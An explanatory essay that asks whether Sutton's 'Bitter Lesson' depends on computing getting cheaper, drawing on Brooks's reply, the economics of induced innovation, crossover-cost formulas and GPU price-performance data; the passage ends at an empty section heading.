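# Does the bitter lesson depend on computing getting cheaper?

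## What does the bitter lesson say about the price of computing?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* on his website on 13 March 2019. In two pages, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of artificial intelligence (AI) research and concluded that general methods running on large amounts of computation beat systems built on human knowledge of the task. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather see their own understanding at work in a machine. He attributed the success of general methods to the price of computing, which falls exponentially and so gives a growing advantage to methods that can use more of it.

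Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him and his former supervisor, Andrew Barto, the 2024 Turing Award for laying the field's foundations (ACM, 2025). He wrote the essay while at DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built the Go program AlphaGo. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI.

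AI researchers use "compute" to mean an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer pays for compute during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) until its outputs fit the data or earn reward. The developer pays again for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Patel notes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a follow-up to the podcast, that most of the compute used on a large language model (a program trained to predict text) goes to running it for users.

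### How the argument runs

Sutton begins by saying that general methods are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", and he calls Moore's law the ultimate reason. Moore's law usually means Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton means something broader, a continuing exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. His argument depends on that falling cost rather than on transistor counts, which can grow without calculations getting cheaper in proportion.

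Sutton says most researchers work as if the compute available to them were constant, which would make human knowledge nearly the only thing they could add. But far more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. How much more depends heavily on how long that period is. If the price halves every two years, a round figure chosen for illustration, the same budget buys 2.8 times as much compute at the end of a three-year project, which a clever hand-built improvement might well match. It buys 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty.

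Sutton grants that researchers could both build in human knowledge and use more computation, but he says the two conflict in practice. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to speed up with more computation. The argument depends heavily on this last point, because if hand-built improvements simply multiplied the gains from cheaper computing, researchers would not have to choose between them.

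Sutton's two general methods are search and learning. A program that searches generates many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and picks the best it can find. With more compute, it can consider more of them. A program that learns adjusts its own parameters from data or experience, and more compute allows a larger model and more examples. Search uses compute mostly while the program is playing or answering, and learning uses it mostly beforehand, in training. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his more recent view that both methods produce variations, evaluate them and keep what works. A faster computer applies a hand-written rule sooner but gets the same answer.

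Four cases carry the history.

- **Chess.** The program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, with special hardware and software. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the result as brute force.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into human knowledge of the game so that their programs could search less, and that effort proved useless once others applied search at scale. Self-play also mattered: by playing against itself, a program learned a value function, an estimate of how good each position is.
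- **Speech recognition.** In a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical entrants did much more computation and won, and deep learning later went further the same way.
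- **Computer vision.** Early researchers programmed computers to look for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for hand-designed image features known as SIFT. Deep neural networks replaced all of this and performed much better, keeping only convolution (scanning the whole picture with the same small filters) and a few similar assumptions.

Sutton sees the same pattern in these examples. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps for a while, but progress levels off and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning. He advises building in only the methods that let a machine discover things for itself.

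### A history, a cause and a forecast

The essay conflates three claims that can be true or false separately. The historical claim is that general methods have won, the causal claim is that they won because computing got cheaper, and the forecast is that they will keep winning.

The historical claim is the best supported, though Sutton chose his four cases to illustrate a lesson and mentions none in which an engineered system was not overtaken. *h1 (2026)*, a paper on automated theorem proving, provides a newer example. It compares a simple loop around a language model with MerLean, a system with a more elaborate workflow. On one benchmark, the loop lagged behind MerLean when it ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.7. With the next model, Opus 4.8, the unchanged loop solved 13 problems to MerLean's 10, at $49.46 per solved problem against $118.35. The researchers acknowledge that MerLean would probably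 improve with the newer model too, so the result shows more about how quickly a new model can erase a careful design's advantage than about the two designs themselves.

The causal claim is harder to establish from Sutton's examples. He gives no figures for compute or its price in any of the four, and he does not measure how much of past progress came from more computing power. His paragraph on vision does not mention computation at all, and for speech he credits huge training sets as well as calculation. Even the clearest case is open to more than one explanation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by self-play without human games. Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, calls such game-playing programs a clean natural experiment and attributes AlphaZero's success to scale and computation. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor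 by not using human knowledge. Separating these two causes would require an experiment that removed the human knowledge while holding compute fixed.

The history of symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit concepts and rules and were long dominant before they lost out, offers indirect support. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence (2026)* attributes their dominance to the scarcity of computation through most of the history of computing. A symbolic description leaves out most of the world so that a slow machine can reason about what remains. On this view, hand-built knowledge was a sensible way to save computation when it was expensive, and should become less valuable as computation gets cheaper.

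Even so, cheaper computing is only one way to get more of it. The compute that a developer can buy is C = B / p, where B is the budget and p is the price of one FLOP. A laboratory with a flat budget gets more compute only if p falls, but a company that doubles its spending every year gets twice as much each year even if p stays constant. Sutton treats falling cost as equivalent to "massively more computation". The difference may have mattered little for most of the period he covers, but it matters when budgets are growing fast. The theorem-proving researchers, for instance, credit their gains to the greater training compute behind each new model, which could have come from cheaper chips, larger budgets, or both.

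This problem also affects Sutton's forecast. If his causal claim is right, general methods will keep winning only if compute keeps growing, and for anyone with a limited budget, that means its price must keep falling. Sutton himself says that with constant computation, using human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". If the causal claim is wrong, the forecast no longer depends on growing compute, but it loses the explanation Sutton called ultimate. It would then have to rest on the historical record alone or on another argument in the essay, which has nothing to do with prices. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so no one will finish writing them down by hand. That is a good reason to expect hand-built systems to level off, but it doesn't show that search and learning could improve further on the same amount of compute.

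A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants. If b = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again. The formula gives the amount of compute an improvement takes but not the price of that compute, which determines whether anyone will pay for it.

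If computing stopped getting cheaper, it would stay as cheap as it had become, and nobody would go back to hand-written chess strategy. But there would no longer be a steady supply of new compute to overtake each round of hand-built improvements. Buchanan remarks that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving, and Sutton has also become careful about predicting that general methods will keep winning. He agreed with Patel that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute. Patel then asked what would happen once millions of AI researchers could do the tuning. Sutton doubted that their expertise would beat learning from experience, but he also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70.

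Sutton is also unsure how to classify large language models. They use massive computation, which makes them look like a case of the lesson, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text, and they scale only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If asked whether built-in knowledge regains its value when data runs out, he would answer that a better learner gets its own data.

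Readers have often taken the essay to make a cruder claim. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper (2025)* describes how a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" grew up around it, and argues that scaling alone is insufficient. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, reads the essay as advice to find the techniques that use compute most effectively and scalably, rather than to use as much as possible. Sutton's wording supports Patel's reading, because he asks for methods that keep improving as computation grows, and people still have plenty of work to do inventing them.

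### Brooks's reply

Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) said in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton was wrong. Several of his objections are about cost.

Brooks began with the success of deep learning in labeling images. The programs were convolutional neural networks, whose designers built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the frame. Such an assumption is called an inductive bias, and it makes a learning system prefer some solutions before it has seen any data. Brooks wrote that a network that had to learn the same fact from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. He offered no measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because a good assumption can substitute for computation. Sutton had himself listed convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep, but the two disagree over whether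 it counts against the lesson. One commenter on Brooks's post sensibly suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

Brooks also argued that people had moved their ingenuity elsewhere and stopped counting it. His example was a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could correct it by building in a way to recognize colors under changing light, or by assembling and labeling an enormous set of training images. Brooks thought the second method put in knowledge just as much as the first. He added that most machine-learning problems needed a person to design a specific network. This objection has weakened since 2019 because developers now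 use one design, the transformer, for text, images and sound, which spreads the work of inventing it over all of them. The point about data has held up better, as Sutton's own remarks on language models show.

Brooks disputed Sutton's premise that computing keeps getting cheaper. Moore's law was slowing, he wrote, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. He also pointed to the end of Dennard scaling around 2006. Until then, transistors had used less power as they shrank, so a chip could do more work without running hotter. After that, faster machines drew more power. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. The twenty-year figure is second-hand, and it concerns the speed of one chip, whereas Sutton's argument concerns the cost of a calculation. Developers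 can buy more chips, and manufacturers can sell chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Brooks objected that these specialized chips tie the hardware to particular kinds of network and that people have to design them, so here too human effort has moved rather than disappeared. His post cannot settle how fast computing has become cheaper or whether it is still doing so, but those are the right questions to ask about Sutton's premise.

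Sutton has since adopted 20 watts as a goal himself. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the company of the game developer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. The company has only just begun, so this is still an ambition. It fits Patel's reading of the essay, that researchers should look for methods that get more out of each unit of compute. It also suggests that Sutton does not think cheaper hardware will be enough by itself.

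Brooks's own lesson was that researchers must take into account the total cost of a solution, and that every solution so far had required substantial human ingenuity. He included energy bills and carbon emissions in that cost, and he worried that training was becoming too expensive for all but very large companies. Sutton could reply that a general method needs the ingenuity only once, while a hand-built system needs it for every task. But that argument also involves the cost of people, and Sutton describes only how the price of computing changes over time.

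## Why would cheaper computing favor general methods?

Sutton's premise is only about the price of computing, but a developer choosing between hiring engineers and buying compute has to compare two prices. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how inventors respond when the price of one input changes relative to another. According to the theory of induced innovation, inventors look for techniques that save whichever input has become relatively expensive. If computing keeps getting cheaper while skilled engineers do not, inventors should keep looking for techniques that use more computing and less engineering. This is close to the bitter lesson, but the theory explains only which techniques inventors look for, not whether they find ones that work.

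### Expensive labor and the search for machines

The British economist John Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*, tried to explain why most inventions seemed to save labor. Beyond wireless, he found it hard to name important ones that saved capital (machinery and other equipment). He proposed that a change in relative prices is itself "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". Capital in Europe had grown faster than the labor force for centuries, so labor had become relatively expensive and inventors had worked on saving it. Hicks considered two other explanations, that labor-saving inventions only seemed more common because they caused more social conflict, and that the science of the previous two centuries happened to favor machines, but he thought neither was enough. He called inventions prompted by price changes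 induced, and he assumed that the others, which he called autonomous, saved labor and capital about equally on balance.

Hicks expected that when an input became cheaper, consumers would buy more of the goods that need a lot of it, firms would adopt known methods that had not been profitable before, and inventors would design new methods that use more of it. All three happen in AI. Cheap compute makes chatbots affordable to sell, and it made neural networks worth using at a large scale decades after researchers first trained small ones. It also gives inventors a reason to design methods that can use more compute. Sutton's history includes both the adoption of old methods and the invention of new ones, but only the invention is induced innovation in Hicks's sense.

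Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, now written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. If the price of compute halves relative to engineers' wages and σ is 2, developers use four times as much compute per engineer, and their spending on compute doubles relative to spending on engineers. With the same price change and a σ of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on compute falls by about 30 percent. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, and they disagree about which describes compute and researchers at AI companies.

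If a method needs a fixed amount of an input at any price, σ is zero. A hand-written chess rule comes close to this. Search and learning let developers use compute in place of engineering, so their invention raised σ. Hicks argued that without new inventions, people use up the best applications of the cheaper input and σ falls, while active invention keeps it high. On this view, cheaper chips would soon have run out of uses in AI if researchers had not also invented methods that could use them.

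Hicks also distinguished induced inventions that pay only at the new prices from those that would have paid at the old prices too if anyone had known of them. A language model trained on trillions of words is the first kind, since nobody could have justified the cost at 1990 prices. A better procedure for training small neural networks is the second kind, since it would have been worth having in 1990. If computing became expensive again, developers would keep the procedure but might well stop training such large models.

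The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk made a similar argument about factories in 1962. He thought that the United States mechanized faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce and expensive. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2009) quotes him adding that the supply of American workers was also slow to respond to higher pay, which made machines more attractive. In the parallel with AI, programmers would correspond to the American workers and chips to the machines. But American interest rates before the Civil War were higher than British ones, so capital may have been even scarcer than labor. High wages alone don't show that a firm should buy machines or that an AI laboratory should buy chips.

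The economist Daron Acemoglu added that scarce labor encourages technical progress if new technology lowers the value of an additional worker, as when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Scarce labor discourages progress if new technology makes workers more valuable, and most standard growth models assume this second case. AI includes both kinds of technology. A network that learns its own image features takes over work that vision researchers used to do by hand, while a faster programming tool makes each researcher more productive.

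### Why would a firm care which input it saves?

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected to Hicks, arguing that when labor costs rise, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labor or capital (quoted in Rosenberg 1969, *The Direction of Technological Change*). For example, a laboratory that spends $1 million on engineers and $1 million on compute gains the same from a technique that cuts either bill by $100,000, so it has no reason to look only for ways to save engineering.

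Economists in the 1960s, beginning with Charles Kennedy, offered a way around this, which Acemoglu surveys in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001). If an input makes up a share s of total cost, making it 1 percent more productive saves about s percent of the total. Suppose engineers' pay doubles in the example, so that it makes up two thirds of total cost. Making engineers 1 percent more productive now saves 0.67 percent of the total, against 0.33 percent for compute. If both improvements are equally difficult, a laboratory that cares only about total cost will work on saving engineering. But this argument depends on an input's share of spending, not on its price. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that spends most of its budget on compute will look for ways to save compute.

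Rosenberg thought that cost incentives were too general to explain what inventors do, because every firm always wants to cut costs. He looked instead at bottlenecks. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a fast forming tool, but their drills could not keep up on the inside, so they adopted a drill with an oil channel that cooled and cleared the cutting edge. High-speed steel, shown in Paris in 1900, could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute instead of about 20, and engineers had to redesign machine tools to withstand the strain. Faster chips could have a similar effect on AI. When a computer can process millions of images, designing features by hand becomes the slow step, which would push researchers toward learning even if nobody compared prices. Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and this applies equally to Sutton's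 examples.

Acemoglu answered Salter by separating the firms that use a technique from the firms that invent and sell it. He also thought the 1960s models were wrong to assume that firms maximize their current rate of cost reduction, because a firm in a market economy maximizes profit. In his model, the yearly profit from a machine used with labor is βp_L^(1/β)L, where L is the amount of labor in the economy, p_L is the price of the goods that labor makes with such machines, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The profit from a machine used with another input, Z, has the same form, βp_Z^(1/β)Z.

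These formulas imply two opposing effects on the incentive to invent. Goods made with a scarce input are more expensive, which raises the profit from inventions used with that input. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) calls this the price effect. An abundant input gives inventors a larger market, which the paper calls the market size effect. The relative strength of the two effects depends on σ. For a given state of technology, the profit from inventing for Z relative to labor is proportional to (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ). If Z is compute and compute per engineer grows a hundredfold, the relative incentive to invent techniques that work with compute rises tenfold when σ is 2 and falls to a hundredth of its previous level when σ is 0.5.

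Inventors can respond to the amount of each input in the economy, even though their customers only want lower total costs. A company that designs a better way to train neural networks can sell it to anyone with chips, so each new data center enlarges its market. But if a company writes rules for reading one kind of X-ray, cheap computing hardly affects its market.

Acemoglu's results support a weaker claim than the bitter lesson. In his models, a more abundant input always induces technical change biased toward it, meaning change that raises the value of another unit of that input relative to the others. This holds even when σ is below 1. In that case inventors work mainly on making labor more productive, but the two inputs are complements, so more productive engineers make additional compute more valuable. Cheaper computing should therefore lead to techniques that make additional compute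 more valuable, but some of them could contain a great deal of human knowledge, such as a hand-designed assumption that helps a model learn from ten times as many examples.

In the Econlib article on the lesson, Buchanan concludes that capital and labor remain complements in AI because people still design training objectives and rate models' answers. These examples show that developers need both inputs, but that is compatible with any finite σ. Whether compute and labor are complements in the economists' sense depends on how much developers shift from one to the other when prices change.

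### When does the general method become cheaper?

A simple model shows how long the switch might take. An engineered method is a system whose performance comes mainly from task knowledge that people wrote into it. Suppose that building one takes L years of work at a yearly wage w, so that it costs wL once and reaches a certain quality. A general method reaches the same quality with C units of compute, each of which costs p₀ today. If the price falls continuously at rate g, the compute costs p₀C·e^(−gt) after t years. Setting this equal to wL and solving for t gives the crossover date:

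t* = ln(p₀C / wL) / g

Suppose the engineered method costs $2 million and the general method costs $200 million today, 100 times more. Suppose also that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after adjusting for inflation, grows 49 percent a year. The compute for the general method then costs $27 million after five years, $3.7 million after ten and $1.7 million after twelve. The formula puts the crossover at ln(100) / ln(1.49) = 4.61 / 0.40, or about 11.5 years. Here g must be the continuous rate, ln(1.49), because using 0.49 would put the crossover two years too early.

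| Cost of the general method today, relative to the engineered method | Years until it becomes cheaper, at 49 percent a year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 11.5 |
| 10,000 times | 23.1 |

Because of the logarithm, each further factor of ten in C delays the crossover by only 5.8 years, and a tenfold error in estimating C shifts it by the same amount. A method that looks hopelessly expensive may therefore become the cheaper option within one career. The date is much more sensitive to g. If prices fall half as fast, the crossover takes twice as long. Wages matter less. If engineers' pay rises 3 percent a year after inflation, the crossover comes after 10.8 years instead of 11.5.

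The formula also shows why building by hand is often the right choice. The engineered method is cheaper for 11.5 years, and a hospital that needs a diagnostic program now should not wait that long to save money. The program's builders make a mistake only if they expect their method to remain cheaper after that. Sutton's advice makes most sense for researchers whose work is supposed to last longer than 11.5 years.

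### Many tasks, one model

The comparison so far covers a single task, but a developer can often use one general system for many. If n tasks each need their own engineered method, the general method is cheaper when its total cost is less than n × wL. In the example with a ratio of 100, the crossover comes earlier with ten tasks, at 5.8 years. With a hundred tasks, the general method costs no more than the engineered ones even if prices fall no further.

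General methods also need engineers to write the training software, run the experiments and collect the data. If that work costs F, the general method becomes cheaper once F plus the cost of compute falls below n × wL, and the formula becomes t* = ln(p₀C / (n·wL − F)) / g, which has a solution only when n × wL is greater than F. Suppose F is three times wL, the cost of one engineered system. With three tasks or fewer, the general method never becomes cheaper, even if compute is free. With four tasks it becomes cheaper after 11.5 years, and with 13 tasks after 5.8 years. Cheap computing therefore helps general methods most when they can serve many tasks, as language models do. It helps less with a controller for a single type of factory machine. The formula also leaves out the cost of inference.

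Companies need capital to cover the large initial cost. In *Bitter Economics*, an essay for the venture-capital firm a16z, Casado (2025) writes that the bitter lesson has led to systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions. He thinks this largely explains why AI companies grow and raise money so differently from earlier ones. Although a16z has an interest in companies needing large investments, the observation fits the model. A company with several billion dollars can buy more compute in a year, but it would struggle to find and manage ten times as many expert engineers.

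### Can money buy the same quality?

The crossover formula assumes that both methods can reach the same quality. If engineered methods have a ceiling that no amount of spending can lift, only the general method can go above it, however much that costs. This part of the argument doesn't need computing to get cheaper, so long as somebody can afford the compute. In chess, the ceiling is harder to identify than Sutton's account suggests. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how Leela, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing an enormous number of games, became the best in the world. The developers of Stockfish, a conventional chess program with a highly efficient search, then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and added it to their program, which can run on a phone. Stockfish then overtook Leela.

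Stockfish is evidence against the idea that careful engineering is a dead end, but it doesn't show that engineering can succeed without learning. Its developers got past their limit by borrowing from the general method that had beaten them, and the search they had refined for years is itself one of Sutton's two general methods. The case suggests that replacing one part of an engineered system can raise its limit. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats each method as a complete package.

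Cheaper compute helps a general method only as far as more compute improves its results. Under the scaling law L = aC^(−b) with b = 0.05, if a developer has a fixed budget and price-performance grows 49 percent a year, the error falls by only about 2 percent a year. Suppose an engineered method starts with 20 percent less error and never improves. The general method needs about 87 times as much compute to match it, which takes 11 years. If the engineered method starts with half the error, the general one needs about a million times as much compute, which takes 35 years. These figures are sensitive to b, and scaling laws usually describe a model's average prediction error, which may not reflect how well the model does a particular job.

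Averages can also hide failures that matter to users. Buchanan describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises an AI system's average quality but leaves unpredictable errors. An AI legal assistant may handle 95 percent of contract reviews well but confidently get a routine clause wrong. A law firm could not compare its cost with that of a hand-built checker at equal quality if the checker covered fewer clauses but never got those wrong.

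For some problems, the compute needed grows so fast with size that cheaper hardware barely helps. Nielsen, a scientist who has published notes on the essay, reproduces a comment by the physicist Kyle Cranmer about lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behavior of particles on a grid of points. Cranmer says that conventional deep learning is nearly hopeless there but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. He suspects that learning without them may take exponentially more data and compute. The DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende replied that the bitter lesson applies more to fields where domain knowledge is weak. Neither of them gives a measurement. As an illustration, if each step up in problem size multiplied the compute by ten, price-performance growth of 49 percent a year would allow one more step every 5.8 years.

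### Add structure now, remove it later

In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture, Hyung Won Chung, then at OpenAI, showed a chart of Sutton's in which the number of calculations that $100 buys rises over more than a century. He gave the trend as ten times more compute every five years, which is about 58 percent a year. At that rate, the crossover in the example would come after exactly ten years instead of 11.5. Chung told the students that compute was getting cheaper faster than they were becoming better researchers, so they should use it rather than compete with it.

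Chung drew performance against compute for methods with different amounts of structure, by which he meant assumptions that researchers build into a model. A method with more structure does better when compute is scarce, and then levels off. One with less structure does worse at first but overtakes it as compute grows. A third, with even less, needs so much compute that it isn't yet worth using. Chung therefore argued that researchers should add the best amount of structure for the compute, data and algorithmic knowledge they have, and remove it later, rather than always choose the least structured method. By the crossover formula, researchers have to wait 11.5 years for a method that costs 100 times more than the engineered one, and 23 years for one that costs 10,000 times more. If they choose the most general method today, they could spend those years waiting while other people do useful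 work with more structured methods.

Martin (2025) quotes a shorter version, in which Chung warns that "these shortcuts will bottleneck further improvement". Martin applies the rule to applications built on language models, which improve so quickly that developers may have to remove last year's workarounds. Chung thought that researchers were good at adding structure and bad at removing it, partly because removing structure, unlike adding something clever, usually doesn't lead to a publication.

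Chung's main example was the transformer. The original 2017 version had an encoder that read the input and a decoder that wrote the output, each with its own parameters, which made sense for translating English into German. Most language models now use a single decoder, with one set of parameters, to do both. Chung argued that the separation makes little sense in a chat, where the answer in one turn becomes part of the input to the next. But the extra structure could still help when it suited the data. He and his colleagues trained both kinds of model to follow instructions on about 1,800 academic tasks. Although they had spent nearly all their time on the decoder-only model, the encoder-decoder model gained more. He guessed that this was because the tasks had long inputs and short answers, so the encoder and decoder had different jobs.

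The evidence for removing structure is weaker than the rule suggests. Older encoders let each word draw on the words after it as well as before it, which Chung recalled adding perhaps 20 points on a question-answering test in 2018. He saw little difference in larger models, but he called this experience highly anecdotal. He also gave another reason for dropping the feature, which is that a chat system that uses it has to process the whole conversation again at every turn, while a one-directional system can store its earlier work. Developers removed this structure partly to save compute, so its removal is not an example of cheap computing making structure unnecessary.

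### The compute curse

Critics compare cheap computing to oil. Countries that discover oil sometimes end up poorer than similar countries without it, which economists call the resource curse. One mechanism is Dutch disease, in which manufacturing shrinks because capital and workers move to the oil industry, where they earn more, even if manufacturing is no less useful than before. The "compute curse" argument is that computing has had the same effect on software and then on AI. Bigger models reliably improve benchmark scores, which investors can understand and journals will publish. Money and talented people therefore leave research whose results take longer to appear or are harder to judge, such as efficient algorithms, interpretable models and formal proofs that a program is correct.

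The most familiar examples of wasted computing come from ordinary software. Many desktop chat programs contain an entire web browser engine, and web pages that show little more than formatted text can take gigabytes of memory. A company that expects faster computers next year has little reason to pay for careful programming now. This is sensible for a single company, because programmers' time is scarce and compute is plentiful. Customers also tend to prefer new features to efficient code, so a company that spent its money on optimization could lose them. But a profession that rarely practices careful engineering may gradually become worse at it.

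If the critics are right, the history that Sutton relies on partly reflects where people put their effort. Engineered methods may have lost in some fields because few good researchers still worked on them. The market size effect would produce this result, since inventors work where there are more customers. But the analogy with oil is imperfect, because oil is already in the ground, while computing gets cheaper only if people keep working on it. No one knows what would have happened if computing had improved more slowly. Researchers might have found more elegant methods, or AI might have made less progress.

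The crossover formula treats wL as fixed, but under the compute curse it stays high because nobody works on lowering it. If a better-funded effort had halved the cost of the engineered method, the crossover would have come 1.7 years later at 49 percent a year, and a tenfold reduction would have delayed it by 5.8 years. To avoid being overtaken, engineers would have had to cut their costs by a third every year, and people writing code by hand probably could not have kept that up for decades. The critics have a stronger case where the neglected alternative was another learning method, because its developers would also have benefited from cheaper computing.

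## How fast has computing become cheaper, and is it still?

The crossover examples used price-performance growth of 49 percent a year, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI for the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. Other measurements of growth in computing speed per dollar range from 31 to 41 percent a year, and memory has improved by less than 10 percent a year. None of these figures covers 2026, when the price of renting an AI chip rose sharply, even for chips several years old.

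### What a dollar buys

Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Researchers can measure a GPU's price-performance using the list price the maker asks at launch, the purchase price customers actually pay, or the hourly rent, which also has to cover the owner's electricity, building, staff and profit. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Most studies use the peak speed on the maker's data sheet, which real programs often don't reach.

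In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar grew about 33 percent a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 of those GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch suspected that this rate was faster because laboratories had spent more on getting the best chips over time, and it considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate of how fast the hardware itself improved.

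The 2022 study counted every GPU model equally, regardless of how many units it sold. For its 2026 series, Epoch AI instead divided the total performance of all the chips sold each quarter, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without the adjustment for inflation, it grew 45 percent a year.

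Growth around that average has been very uneven. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker. The price of an existing chip falls slowly. Epoch puts the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the previous generation, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Computing gets cheaper mainly because better chips replace old ones, even though each generation tends to cost more. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, which also works out to about 49 percent a year over nine years.

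The agreement is reassuring, but the three years of data include only one change of generation. The interval of 36 to 66 percent reflects the scatter among twelve quarters, so it is of little use for predicting whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

Part of what buyers pay for a chip is the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own data centers, delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper for a while by reducing profit margins, even if chips didn't improve.

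### Shorter numbers and slower memory

A chip can also calculate faster by using less precise numbers. Scientific programs often store each number in 64 bits (binary digits), and older GPU comparisons use 32, but neural networks work well with 16 and sometimes with 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so a maker can advertise a chip as twice as fast when the only change is less precise arithmetic. Epoch's 2026 series corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The correction may be a little too strict for AI, since a developer who can train the same model with fewer bits per number does save money.

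*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025, using launch prices not adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar grew 31.3 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 40.8 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the difference came from one-time improvements, as Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and special circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, but the researchers say that such figures mix 16-bit and 4-bit speeds and are nearly twice as high as theirs. They doubt that chipmakers can keep using fewer bits per number.

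Memory has improved much more slowly. Over the same period, a dollar bought 9 percent more memory capacity each year and 7.8 percent more bandwidth, the speed at which data moves. A chip stores a model's parameters in memory beside the processor and has to move them to the processor before calculating with them. Some programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so a faster processor barely speeds them up.

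| Measurement | Period | Growth per dollar, each year | Years until a method costing 100 times more becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 32-bit speed | 2006–2021 | 33% | 16.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed | 2007–2025 | 31% | 16.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed | 2007–2025 | 41% | 13.5 |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 11.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory capacity | 2007–2025 | 9% | 53 |
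| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 8% | 61 |

The last column shows the result of the crossover formula for each rate. The date shifts by about five years depending on which study of computing speed is used, but a method that depends entirely on memory bandwidth would take about six decades to catch up. Few methods depend on it that heavily, and data sheets can understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. For running agents, at least, newer chips are improving faster than their peak speeds suggest.

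### Where the extra compute came from

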